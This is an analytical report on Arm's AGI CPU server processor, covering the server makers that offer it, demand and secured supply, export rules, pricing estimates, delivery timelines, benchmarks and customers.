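Arm called Quanta a lead partner, but there is no public evidence that Quanta has built an AGI CPU server. It may be doing so without saying so, since a company that builds servers to a customer's design has no reason to announce them, and the customer may forbid it. Quanta built some of the first Open Compute servers for Facebook, now Meta, so it is an obvious candidate to build Meta's AGI CPU machines. That would explain why Arm called it a lead partner when it had no product to show. But neither Meta nor Quanta has confirmed this, and Meta also uses other manufacturers.

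A very large company could ask Quanta to build an AGI CPU server, but a smaller buyer that wants a standard model has none to choose from.

### Servers from accelerator makers

Some companies plan to sell the AGI CPU inside an AI system, where it supports their own accelerators. Rebellions, a South Korean chip company, is the furthest along. Mujtaba's *ARM Partners With SK Telecom & Rebellions To Power Agentic AI* reproduces a press release in which Rebellions, SK Telecom and Arm announced plans to develop such a server, and by October Rebellions could show its RebelServer.

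The name RebelServer can be misleading because Rebellions already used it for a machine with AMD processors. The March datasheet for Rebellions' *RebelServer* (2026) lists eight accelerator cards and two 32-core AMD EPYC 9355 processors in a 5U chassis, and an April revision still lists AMD processors. According to the datasheets, companies and governments use hundreds of racks, but these cannot be AGI CPU machines because Arm had only just announced the chip.

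If Rebellions replaced the two AMD processors with two AGI CPUs, the server would go from 64 cores to as many as 272, while the processors' combined heat rating would rise only from 560 to 600 watts. The AGI CPU has 12 memory channels, as the AMD processor does, so the server would still take 24 modules. The extra cores would be useful if the same machine ran agents' tools as well as the AI model, but many would sit idle if it ran only the model. Rebellions has not published a specification, price or date for the new version, so a buyer asking for a quote on a RebelServer would need to check which processor it contains.

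FuriosaAI, also from South Korea, has not announced a server model that combines the AGI CPU with its RNGD accelerator. An RNGD card uses 180 watts, less than a third as much as the largest graphics cards. Seventy-two would draw about 13 kilowatts, so if the two companies have tested the cards and servers together, an air-cooled rack of Supermicro's 5U servers would be much easier to fill with RNGD cards than with 600-watt cards.

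Arm's *The agentic inflection point* shows how accelerators from Rebellions, FuriosaAI and the American company Positron could work with the AGI CPU in a cluster. The cluster design is an outline for system designers, and customers cannot order it. Positron called the AGI CPU a "natural foundation" for AI infrastructure in March but has not announced a server that uses it.

Arm's product page lists no servers from any other maker, including Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, two of the biggest server brands among ordinary businesses. A company that buys only from one of them would need a new supplier to get an AGI CPU.

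### What a customer can order

An order placed in early December 2026 would at best reserve a machine for 2027. Supermicro is the safest choice for a buyer who needs a delivery date. It offers the general-purpose 2U server singly or by the rack in its June brief. But it still labeled the short-depth model "Coming Soon" in July, and it does not seem to have announced since then that any of the five models is shipping.

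ASRock Rack will discuss availability with customers who contact it. Lenovo directs interested cloud providers to their sales representatives, who may be able to arrange a sample. A customer that only wants to test its software on the chip could ask for time on a sample instead of buying a server. Supermicro offers free remote testing of its machines but has not said whether these include one with an AGI CPU.

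Buyers who cannot wait for Supermicro's AGI CPU servers can buy its servers with AMD's EPYC 9006 processors, the 2nm generation with up to 256 cores. Supermicro (2026) said on 11 November that it was shipping these AMD servers. Its first AGI CPU servers are due in production two to four months after that announcement, and its liquid-cooled racks five to seven months after. Supermicro loses little if Arm is late because it can sell customers servers with either chip.

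The table gives calendar quarters. "None given" means that the company has not published a date.

| Server | AGI CPUs | Cooling | Size and rack | Samples | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro ARS-222H-NR | 2 | Air | 2U, 19-inch | Q3 2026 (probably) | Q1 2027 (probably) |
| Supermicro ARS-522GP-NR | 2, plus up to 8 accelerators | Air | 5U, 19-inch | Q3 2026 | Q1 2027 |
| Supermicro ARS-212HE-FNR | 1 | Air | 2U, short depth, 19-inch | Q4 2026 | Q1 2027 |
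| Supermicro ARS-242TP-QNR-LCC | 8 per chassis, 128 per rack | Liquid | 2OU, ORv3 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 |
| Supermicro ARS-142TP-QNR-LCC | 8 per chassis, 336 per rack | Liquid | 1OU, ORW | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 |
| ASRock Rack 2OU2N-ARM | 2 | Probably air | 2OU, ORv3 | None given | None given |
| ASRock Rack 1U4E1S-ARM | 1 | Air | 1U, 19-inch | None given | None given |
| Lenovo HR650a V3 | 2 | Probably air | 2U, probably 19-inch | Second half of 2026 | Not yet decided |
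| Quanta or QCT | No server announced | – | – | – | – |
| Rebellions RebelServer, AGI CPU version | Not published | Not published | Not published | None given | None given |

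## Orders and the capacity to fill them

The number of AGI CPU servers that reach customers depends first on how many processors Arm can get made. By May 2026, customers wanted more than $2 billion worth of processors for Arm's fiscal 2027 and 2028, but Arm had arranged manufacturing for only $1 billion worth. Arm has since found more capacity and hopes to sell up to $2 billion worth, though it has not said how much of the extra supply is certain.

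### Demand, orders, supply and revenue

Demand is what customers tell Arm they would like to buy. It includes forecasts, which customers can usually cut without a penalty. A sales pipeline is the total value of possible deals, including those still under negotiation. On the July earnings call, Haas described the $2 billion as a "demand pipeline", so he seems to treat the two as the same.

A purchase order is firmer because the customer formally requests a set quantity at a set price, though the contract may let the customer postpone or cancel. Secured supply is the value of the chips for which Arm says it has manufacturing capacity. Revenue comes last, when Arm delivers the chips.

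Suppose a customer's demand for processors is $100 million and its orders total $60 million, but Arm can get only $40 million worth made by March 2028. Arm's revenue from this customer over the two fiscal years then cannot exceed $40 million.

News reports sometimes confuse customer demand with forecast revenue. Wccftech ran a headline saying that Arm had doubled its revenue forecast for the chip to $2 billion. The article repeats Arm's wording, which was about customer demand. Arm had left its revenue outlook at $1 billion.

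Demand figures tend to be too high during a shortage. A company that needs 10,000 processors may ask Arm, AMD and Intel for 10,000 each and buy from whoever delivers first. Arm has not said whether it adjusts its demand figure for these duplicate requests.

### From March to November

The table covers fiscal 2027 and 2028 together.

| 2026 | Demand | Supply | Arm's revenue outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
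| March | Over $1 billion | In place for $1 billion | $1 billion |
| May | Over $2 billion | In place for $1 billion | $1 billion |
| July | Over $2 billion, and higher than in May | Secured for $1 billion, with progress on more | $1 billion, possibly more |
| September | No new figure | No new figure | More confident of $2 billion |
| November | No new figure, but orders run into calendar 2027 | Increased by an unstated amount | Up to $2 billion |

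At the March launch, Child said that Arm had "line of sight" to more than $1 billion of demand, the vast majority of it in fiscal 2028. On the May earnings call, according to *ARM Holdings PLC (ARM) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript from the Taiwanese investment site statementdog, he said investors should assume $90 million to $100 million at first, apparently meaning the last quarter of fiscal 2027. That leaves about $900 million for fiscal 2028, or $225 million a quarter. If Arm reaches $2 billion in total, the average rises to about $475 million a quarter.

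Child also said in July that Arm would report chip sales separately once they made up at least 10% of its revenue. The first quarter of sales probably won't qualify, because $100 million is about 6% of the $1.54 billion in total revenue that Arm expects for the previous quarter. At $225 million a quarter, chips should pass 10% during fiscal 2028, and investors could then compare Arm's forecasts with actual sales.

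Demand doubled in the six weeks after the launch. Haas said in May that some launch customers had raised their forecasts and that other customers, whom Arm had not named in March, were asking how quickly they could get processors. "We're sold out," said one of the executives, probably Haas. The transcript attributes the remark to Child, but it mislabels several of Haas's answers.

Haas said customers responded quickly because many of them already run software on Arm processors and because they can buy complete racks from Supermicro, Lenovo and ASRock Rack. The second reason was premature. Wccftech reported that customers could already order these systems, but Arm did not expect to sell its first production chips until early 2027, so nobody could deploy the racks quickly in large numbers. The first reason is sound, but customers whose software already runs on Arm can also switch more easily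 to renting Amazon's Graviton processors or buying Nvidia's Vera if Arm keeps them waiting.

By July, Haas said Arm had customers for all three main uses of data center processors: ordinary servers, machines that feed work to accelerators, and AI agents. He also mentioned Oracle's cloud business, but did not say clearly whether it had ordered the chip.

Arm announced in July that it had secured the capacity for $1 billion of chips, but Haas had said in May that supply for that amount was already in place in March, including wafers, packaging, testing and memory. Suppliers may have promised the capacity in March and signed contracts later. It is also odd that Haas included memory, since he had told Thompson that Arm was not buying any.

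Timm Schulze-Melander, an analyst at Rothschild & Co Redburn, asked on the July call whether Arm could have 99% of what it needed and still be held up by one small part. Haas replied that there was no "single point of failure" and that Arm knew its suppliers' capabilities well. A few minutes earlier, he had described a severe shortage of wafers, substrates, test equipment and memory. Both can be true if Arm has a second source or a reserve for each part, but his assurance can hardly cover the memory modules that customers have to source themselves.

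In September Haas told CNBC's Jim Cramer that he was much more confident than in July of supplying $2 billion worth of chips or more, according to 金融界's *“CPU文艺复兴”正在上演! Arm(ARM.US)更有信心兑现20亿美元展望，AI智能体掀起CPU需求巨浪* (2026). 格隆汇's *Arm CEO：对新款AI芯片达成20亿美元营收目标信心进一步增强* (2026) also describes his confidence as being about supply. Haas did not announce a new figure for secured capacity.

Arm was a little more cautious in its November results, speaking of revenue of "up to" $2 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润1.30亿美元降45%* (2026). It also reported purchase orders from several customers extending into calendar 2027. These orders are better evidence than forecasts, but neither 凤凰网 nor 羅 gives their value, so they could cover most of the $2 billion or only the first few months of deliveries.

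Financial analysts still regard supply as the main uncertainty. In August, Futurum Research's *Arm Q1 FY 2027* (2026) named supply and execution as what would limit the business. After the November results, Goldman Sachs said investors would be watching Arm's ability to supply the chip, according to 羅. The bank, which was also worried about weak royalties, kept its recommendation to sell Arm's shares.

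### Customers in China

Arm said in July that it had added several customers in the United States and China. It did not name them, and it has not said how much of the $2 billion comes from China. Neither analysts nor Arm's executives raised export rules on the call.

Export rules have limited Arm's licensing of its fastest server designs to Chinese customers before. The Financial Times reported in December 2022 that Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, could not license Arm's Neoverse V-series cores because Arm expected the American and British governments to refuse permission. When Arm listed its shares in 2023, it warned investors that its fastest Neoverse designs needed an export license for some Chinese customers. The AGI CPU uses Neoverse V3, a later and faster core in the same series.

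A company that buys the chip does not get its design. Governments control designs partly because a company that obtains one can learn from it and build its own processors, so they may allow the sale of a chip while restricting the technology behind it. Intel and AMD have sold server processors in China for years.

American limits on AI chips probably do not apply to the AGI CPU either. Under the rules of October 2023, a chip's score is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Restrictions can apply only to chips that score 1,600 or more. If each of the AGI CPU's 136 cores does 128 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers at 3.2 gigahertz, the chip does about 56 trillion operations per second and scores about 900.

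Sales to some Chinese buyers would need a license anyway. The United States restricts sales for military use or supercomputers, and sales to companies on its Entity List, which includes the large server maker Inspur. It has also changed its chip rules several times. Arm has not said whether it needs licenses for its Chinese customers or already has them. If Arm lost these sales, it could probably sell the processors elsewhere as long as demand exceeds supply.

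### What $1 billion buys

Arm has not published a price for the AGI CPU, so any conversion from dollars to hardware depends on an assumed price. At $5,000 a chip, $1 billion buys 200,000 processors, or about 3,300 of Arm's air-cooled racks. The table also shows results at $2,500 and $10,000 a chip. The earlier estimate of how much memory Arm's customers would need used the $10,000 price.

| Assumed price | Processors for $1 billion | Air-cooled racks (60 processors each) | Power for the racks |
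|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | 400,000 | about 6,700 | 240 megawatts |
| $5,000 | 200,000 | about 3,300 | 120 megawatts |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | about 1,700 | 60 megawatts |

These are modest amounts. The largest AI data center sites are designed for 1,000 megawatts or more, so a company of Meta's size could install all the processors in any row at one site. Arm has not said how much of its first supply will go to Meta.

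At $5,000 a chip, the memory for $1 billion worth of processors would cost customers about $4 billion, twice the earlier estimate.

Arm's expected profit margin suggests the price may be near the lower end of the table. At a gross margin of 40%, a $5,000 chip costs Arm $3,000. The silicon should cost far less. A 3nm wafer costs roughly $20,000 by industry estimates. If it yields about 70 processors, as in the earlier example, each contains about $300 worth of silicon. The substrate, assembly and testing might add a few hundred dollars.

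More than $2,000 of the cost would remain unexplained. Some of it could be the ASIC partner's markup, and some could be design fees and masks spread over few chips. If those charges are very high, the price could still be $5,000 or more. Otherwise the price is probably lower, and Arm will ship more processors per $1 billion than the $5,000 row shows.

Arm's revenue can also grow without more chips. If Arm raised its prices by 10%, the supply it had secured for $1 billion in revenue would bring in $1.1 billion. In July, Arm was still deciding how far higher costs should affect its prices, according to an answer that a second transcript of the call, *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), attributes to Child. Part of the increase from $1 billion to $2 billion may therefore come from higher prices or from selling more of the expensive versions. Arm has not given the number of processors,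 which would be more useful to server makers planning for 2027.

### Why another $1 billion was hard to find

In July, Vivek Arya of Bank of America put the market for data center processors at $50 billion and asked what was stopping Arm from securing "just $1 billion more" for the following year. Haas blamed a general shortage of parts and said that even rivals with their own factories could not meet demand.

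The remark about factories can only refer to Intel, because AMD, like Arm, has its chips made at TSMC. Intel's statements to investors in January 2026 support the remark. The company said that it could not make enough server processors and that its supply would be tightest in the first quarter. AMD, by contrast, said in February that it had been increasing its supply of server processors and expected to continue through the year.

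In the second quarter of 2026, AMD's data center revenue rose 107% from a year earlier to $6.7 billion, and Intel's data center and AI revenue rose 59% to about $6.3 billion, according to 金融界. That is a combined quarterly increase of almost $6 billion, while Arm was looking for an extra $1 billion over two years. Some of the increase came from higher prices, and AMD's figure includes AI accelerators. Even so, large suppliers were able to get more chips made in a tight market.

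Arm also needs very few wafers. At 70 processors per wafer, 200,000 processors would take fewer than 3,000 wafers. At $20,000 per wafer, that would be less than 1% of TSMC's quarterly 3nm revenue. Even at $2,500 per processor, $1 billion worth of processors would take fewer than 6,000 wafers.

Chips and parts were scarce, as Haas said, but Arm's position as a newcomer probably better explains why it could not secure supply for another $1 billion in orders. AMD has ordered from TSMC for years and can reserve capacity well in advance. Arm depended on its ASIC partner to help it get wafers, and it learned only after the March launch that it needed twice as many. It also needed substrates and test capacity for the extra chips, and a shortage of either would have limited its output however many wafers it had.

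A lack of money probably didn't keep Arm from filling more orders. At a 40% margin, another $1 billion in chip sales would cost it about $600 million. Arm had $3.62 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to 凤凰网, so it could afford to pay suppliers early to reserve capacity.

Arm also had more time than Arya's question implied. By the earlier estimate, a processor reaches a customer four to six months after TSMC starts its wafer. TSMC could therefore start a wafer as late as autumn 2027 and the chips could still count toward revenue by March 2028. Arm did not need all the extra capacity in July 2026, and some of it could come from the 3nm fab that TSMC plans to open in Tainan in the first half of 2027. This may be why Haas grew more confident even though the shortage had not eased.

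### The $15 billion target

Arm expects the chip business to bring in about $15 billion in fiscal 2031, the year ending in March 2031. Child announced the target in March and said growth would come from selling more chips at a higher average price, as later processors become more complex.

If Arm sells $900 million worth of chips in fiscal 2028, it would have to multiply its sales by about 17 in three years, or by two and a half each year. If it sells $1.9 billion worth, it would have to double its sales every year.

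A higher price would reduce the number of chips required. At an average price of $5,000, Arm would need to sell 380,000 processors to bring in $1.9 billion in fiscal 2028. In fiscal 2031, it would need to sell 1.5 million, about four times as many, if the average price rose to $10,000, or 3 million if it stayed at $5,000.

Gary Mobley, an analyst at StoneX, asked in July whether the target allowed for supply problems. Haas said Arm had based the target on its view of supply in March. He acknowledged that supply had since become an issue, but left the target unchanged.

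Arm's only figure for future supply is Child's estimate that industry wafer capacity will grow by 70% to 100% as new factories open in 2028 and 2029. He did not make clear whether he meant growth per year or over the whole period. If he meant the whole period and Arm kept the same share of capacity, $1.9 billion of sales would grow to between $3.2 billion and $3.8 billion at constant prices. Doubling the price would raise that to at most $7.6 billion. Even then, Arm would have to double its share of capacity to reach $15 billion, in competition with AMD, Nvidia and its own licensees.

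If Child meant 70% to 100% a year, the target is much easier to reach. Two years of such growth would multiply capacity by 2.9 to 4. If the price also doubled and Arm's share stayed the same, its sales would reach $11 billion to $15 billion.

Growth in demand has made Arm's $15 billion target look less ambitious. In March Arm estimated that data center processors would be a $100 billion market by fiscal 2031, so its target was 15% of the total. AMD forecast $120 billion in May and $220 billion in July, and $15 billion is about 7% of the larger figure. Child said in July that Arm had higher internal targets and could do much better than $15 billion if it won the share it had originally expected. A 15% share of $220 billion would be $33 billion in sales.

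But a larger market also means more competition for wafers, and the companies' forecasts cannot all come true. Arya pointed out in May that AMD expected to keep half the market, while Intel and the cloud companies' own processors would take much of the rest. Haas joked that if Arm, AMD and Intel each claimed 50%, the total would be "some crazy number". He predicted that Arm-based processors, including those made by Nvidia, Amazon and other licensees, would have the largest share by the end of the decade.

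Arm would also need far more money than it does now. At the 50% gross margin it hopes to earn by then, making $15 billion worth of chips would cost $7.5 billion in one year. That is more than Arm's revenue in fiscal 2026, and Arm would have to commit much of it to suppliers before its customers had paid.

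## Delivery dates from March 2026 to early 2027

In March 2026 Arm promised that AGI CPU servers would be more widely available in the second half of the year. In November it said it expected the first commercial deliveries between January and March 2027. Customers will therefore get production servers later than Arm suggested in March. But Arm probably did not postpone the start of chip sales, because its finance chief had apparently been telling investors since May to expect it in that same quarter.

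### What Arm said and when

| 2026 | Speaker | Wording | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Arm, launch release | "early systems available now" | Test servers for selected customers |
| 24 March | Arm, launch release | "broader availability expected in the second half of the year" | More customers can get servers by December |
| 29 July | Haas, earnings call | "Initial product has now been delivered to multiple customers" | Small numbers of chips or servers |
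| 29 July | Child, earnings call | Shipping starts "at the end of this year" | Commercial sales start by March 2027 |
| 15 October | Arm, summit blog | "Production systems" | Server designs close to final |
| 4 November | Arm, quarterly results | First commercial deliveries in the fourth quarter of FYE27 | Chips for customers' orders, January to March 2027 |

The November statement seems to be the latest. In late November, Arm's news list included an article titled "Arm AGI CPU is coming to Oracle Cloud Infrastructure", but no announcement that deliveries had begun.

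On launch day, Awad called the chip "production-ready silicon", which suggests a finished design that a factory can make in volume. ServeTheHome reported from the same event that the chip would be in production later in 2026. Both statements can be true, because a design can be ready for production months before anyone makes it in quantity.

### From test unit to recorded sale

During sampling, a chip company may lend its test units to customers and server makers, give them away or charge for them.

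"Initial product" has no standard definition. Haas may have meant test units or a first small batch of the finished chip. Either would fit his statement that several customers had received it.

A commercial delivery fills a purchase order with chips the customer can use to run a live service, usually with a warranty and in much larger numbers. Arm records revenue when the buyer takes control of the chips. If the buyer is a server maker, this can happen weeks before a data center receives a finished server.

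Suppose a cloud company receives ten test servers in June 2026 and orders 5,000 processors in September. Arm delivers the processors to a server maker in February 2027, the servers arrive in April, and the cloud company starts renting them out in June. Arm could truthfully say in July 2026 that it had delivered initial product, and in November that commercial deliveries were still to come. At an assumed price of $5,000 per processor, Arm would record $25 million of revenue for January to March, before the servers containing those processors reached the data center.

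On the same July call, Haas said customers already had initial product, while Child implied that shipping had not started. Neither corrected the other, so they were almost certainly talking about different events.

### Whether "this year" ended in December or March

Child was answering Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho, who had asked when Arm would report chip sales separately. Child said the first milestone was "as soon as we start shipping", which would be "at the end of this year". Wang took this to mean the end of calendar 2026. If that was right, Arm's November statement delayed the date by up to three months.

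Wang's reading is the ordinary meaning of the words, and it fits the March promise of servers in the second half of 2026. Child could have been thinking of December, since a few minutes earlier he had spoken of "FYE 2027 or calendar 2026" as if they were the same period.

But the rest of the call, in Arm's transcript, points to the fiscal year. In his prepared remarks, Child promised an update on chip sales with the third-quarter results, when Arm would have "better visibility of Q4 2027 and fiscal 2028". Since fiscal 2028 comes next, "Q4 2027" must be the fiscal quarter from January to March 2027. He did not mention any sales in the quarter before it.

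An answer about profit margins also supports the fiscal reading. The speaker, probably Child, said the expected margin for the first chip applied to "Q4 of this year as well as for next year" and promised more detail "before we go into Q4, so at the end of Q3". If he had meant calendar quarters, the update would have been due around the end of September, when Arm had no results to publish. The fiscal reading is much closer, although Arm publishes its third-quarter results a few weeks after the fourth quarter has begun.

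Child also used "this year" to mean the fiscal year elsewhere on the call, for example when he forecast royalty growth. In his answer to Rakesh, he immediately added that he expected the separate revenue line in "FYE 2028".

On the May earnings call, Child told investors to assume $90 million to $100 million of initial chip revenue, apparently in the last quarter of fiscal 2027. If he meant that quarter, Arm was already planning for sales to start in the quarter it named in November.

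Child therefore most likely meant the end of March 2027, and the date did not slip between July and November. Both readings could be right if Arm ships the first chips in the last days of December and customers receive them in January. However, the evidence for a stable plan goes back only to May, and Arm may have hoped in March to start selling chips sooner.

### The March promise by early December

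By early December 2026, several customers had received chips or servers to test, and Arm's partners had shown servers in public. Supermicro had planned to supply samples of its air-cooled models in the second half of the year. No customer was known to have received AGI CPU servers in commercial quantities.

Arm could argue that it kept its promise of "broader availability". It said in March 2026 that "early systems" were available, so the promise could just mean that more customers would get early systems, and more did. The chip has probably entered production too, because TSMC had to start the wafers in the second half of 2026 for Arm to deliver processors by March 2027.

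Most readers would instead have taken the promise to mean that customers could buy a server and have it delivered. That is what "available" normally means for a server, and Arm made the promise in a sentence about server makers helping to speed up the chip's introduction. By that standard, Arm has missed its target, even with a few weeks of 2026 left, because it expects no commercial deliveries before January.

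Arm has not explained why its delivery date is later than it promised. Shortages may have contributed. Statementdog's summary of the May call lists limited wafer, memory and packaging capacity as a short-term constraint on AGI CPU shipments. But Arm may never have planned large sales in 2026. At the launch, Child said the vast majority of the expected demand would come in fiscal 2028, which begins in April 2027. That gave investors reason to expect few sales in 2026, although customers could expect servers by Christmas based on the press release.

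### The October benchmarks

In October Arm publicized what it called "independent" benchmarks of the AGI CPU. The benchmarks compared the chip with AMD's EPYC 9755 on seven workloads meant to represent what AI agents do. The AGI CPU was 20% faster per chip on average, and its modeled performance per rack was nearly twice as high, according to *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* (Uko, 2026).

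Arm developed the test method with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI. Meta helped design the AGI CPU, OpenAI plans to use it, and Fujitsu designs its own Arm-based processors. So even if an outside laboratory ran the tests, companies with an interest in Arm's success helped decide what to measure. Uko doesn't name the tester or the machine in the article's summary. Without those details, the results are weak evidence that working servers exist outside Arm.

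The rack result is also less direct than the chip result because it was "modeled", meaning calculated from smaller tests. It does not show that anyone has run a full rack of AGI CPUs.

The calculation seems to depend heavily on power. AMD rates the EPYC 9755 at 500 watts, and Arm rates the AGI CPU at 300. If the processors were the only parts using power, a rack could hold 1.67 times as many of Arm's chips as AMD's. Multiplying that by the 20% lead per chip gives 2.0, almost exactly the 1.99 that Arm reported.

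But memory, drives and fans use power too. By the earlier estimate, which allowed for them, 33 kilowatts could run 60 AGI CPUs or 44 AMD processors. Arm's lead would then be about 1.6 times. The AMD server might need more power for fans and conversion losses, which would increase that lead somewhat.

The AGI CPU has 136 cores and the EPYC 9755 has 128, so a 20% lead per chip is only about 13% per core. This is more plausible than the earlier estimate, based only on the rack figure, that each Arm core would have to do almost 1.4 times as much work as an AMD core. If the lead per core is that small, most of the claimed advantage per rack comes from the chip's lower power rating.

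### Which customers are using it

Verda, a European cloud provider, is the only company for which Arm has named a deployment in a dated announcement. In April, Ramirez referred to "deployment at Verda" in the subtitle of an article about the AGI CPU. This was three months before Haas spoke of initial product, so it was probably a small number of early servers. In May, Wccftech's *Arm doubles AGI CPU revenue forecast to 2 billion by 2028* still described the company as one of several cloud providers lining up for supply. (The article calls it "Vera", which is the name of Nvidia's competing processor.)

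Meta has the closest connection to the chip. Santosh Janardhan, its head of infrastructure, said at the launch that Meta had worked on the AGI CPU "to deploy an efficient compute platform". He was describing the project's purpose, and Meta does not appear to have confirmed since that the chip runs any of its services. As co-developer, Meta has very likely tested it, but other buyers cannot judge from tests how the chip performs in daily use.

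Meta has another source of Arm processors. Amazon's cloud business has announced a multi-year agreement with Meta to deploy tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for AI agents, according to a July summary by Arm (2026). At the assumed price of $5,000 a chip, the first $1 billion of AGI CPU sales would supply about 27 million cores, and the Amazon agreement could give Meta as many. If Arm delivers late, Meta can probably wait more easily than a smaller customer.

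Arm states on its product page that OpenAI and Cloudflare are "already using" AGI CPU servers, a claim that would be more convincing if either customer confirmed it. OpenAI appeared on stage at the launch, and its work on the test method suggests that it had access to the chip, but it does not seem to have said publicly that it has put the servers into service. In its launch statement, published by Arm, Cloudflare praises the chip's performance and energy efficiency but does not mention an installation.

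Arm announced in June that Oracle's cloud business would join what it calls the AGI CPU ecosystem (Awad, *Oracle Cloud Infrastructure joins the Arm AGI CPU ecosystem*). The Next Web went further with the headline *ByteDance and Oracle are using Arm's in-house AGI CPU*. But in November Oracle was still planning to offer the chip to its cloud customers in autumn 2027 (吳, 2026, *甲骨文雲2027年將推Arm AGI CPU 安謀晶片雲端市佔躍升*). Oracle may have been testing the chip in June, but it was more than a year away from renting it out.

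The headline is no better as evidence that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had AGI CPUs in regular use. Haas said in July that Arm had added customers in China, so ByteDance may well be one of them, but that would not show regular use.

Judging by Oracle's date of autumn 2027, cloud customers may have to wait at least five months after the end of the quarter in which Arm plans its first commercial deliveries. Oracle will need time to install and test the servers, and other customers may be ahead of it in the queue. Oracle's customers can already rent Nvidia's Vera CPU on its own, as Roach (2026) reported in October in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*.

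Developers can also prepare software for the AGI CPU on Microsoft's Cobalt 200, which is based on the same compute subsystem. Virtual machines with the chip are generally available, according to Arm's news list. Testing on Cobalt 200 would reveal most software problems, but it would not predict the AGI CPU's exact speed because the two chips have different memory and power limits.

### When sales will appear in Arm's accounts

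The first commercial sales should appear in Arm's results for January to March 2027, which it will probably publish in May. Arm will probably include them in "license and other revenue", because it plans to report chip sales on a separate line only once they reach 10% of revenue, which Child expected in fiscal 2028. It could still give the amount in its letter to shareholders.

Arm expects revenue of $1.54 billion for October to December 2026, according to 凤凰网科技. If licensing and royalties stayed at that level, chip sales would need to reach $171 million a quarter, one-ninth of that amount, to make up 10% of total revenue. If licensing and royalties grew by 20% to about $1.85 billion, chip sales would need to reach $205 million.

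The table shows the chip business's share of total revenue in both cases. The sales figures are the starting amount Child gave in May and the fiscal 2028 quarterly averages implied by Arm's $1 billion and $2 billion outlooks.

| Chip sales in a quarter | Share if other revenue is $1.54 billion | Share if other revenue is $1.85 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 6% | 5% |
| $225 million | 13% | 11% |
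| $475 million | 24% | 20% |

If Arm sells only $1 billion of chips over the two years, it may pass the threshold narrowly, and perhaps not in every quarter. Licensing revenue varies with the timing of large deals, and *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that most of Arm's growth in the September quarter came from such deals. A strong licensing quarter could push the chip share below 10% even if chip sales did not fall. Child did not say whether Arm would apply the test to a single quarter or a full year.

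The earliest report likely to include a separate line is the one for April to June 2027, which Arm would normally publish in late July. The line could appear later if most of the chips arrive later in the fiscal year.

Chip sales should show up in Arm's gross margin before then. In the September quarter the margin was 97.9%, excluding certain costs such as share-based pay. If Arm added $100 million of chip sales at a 40% margin to $1.54 billion of other revenue at 97.9%, its overall margin would fall to about 94.4%. A drop of that size in the January-to-March results would be good evidence that Arm had begun selling chips in quantity, even if it did not publish the amount.
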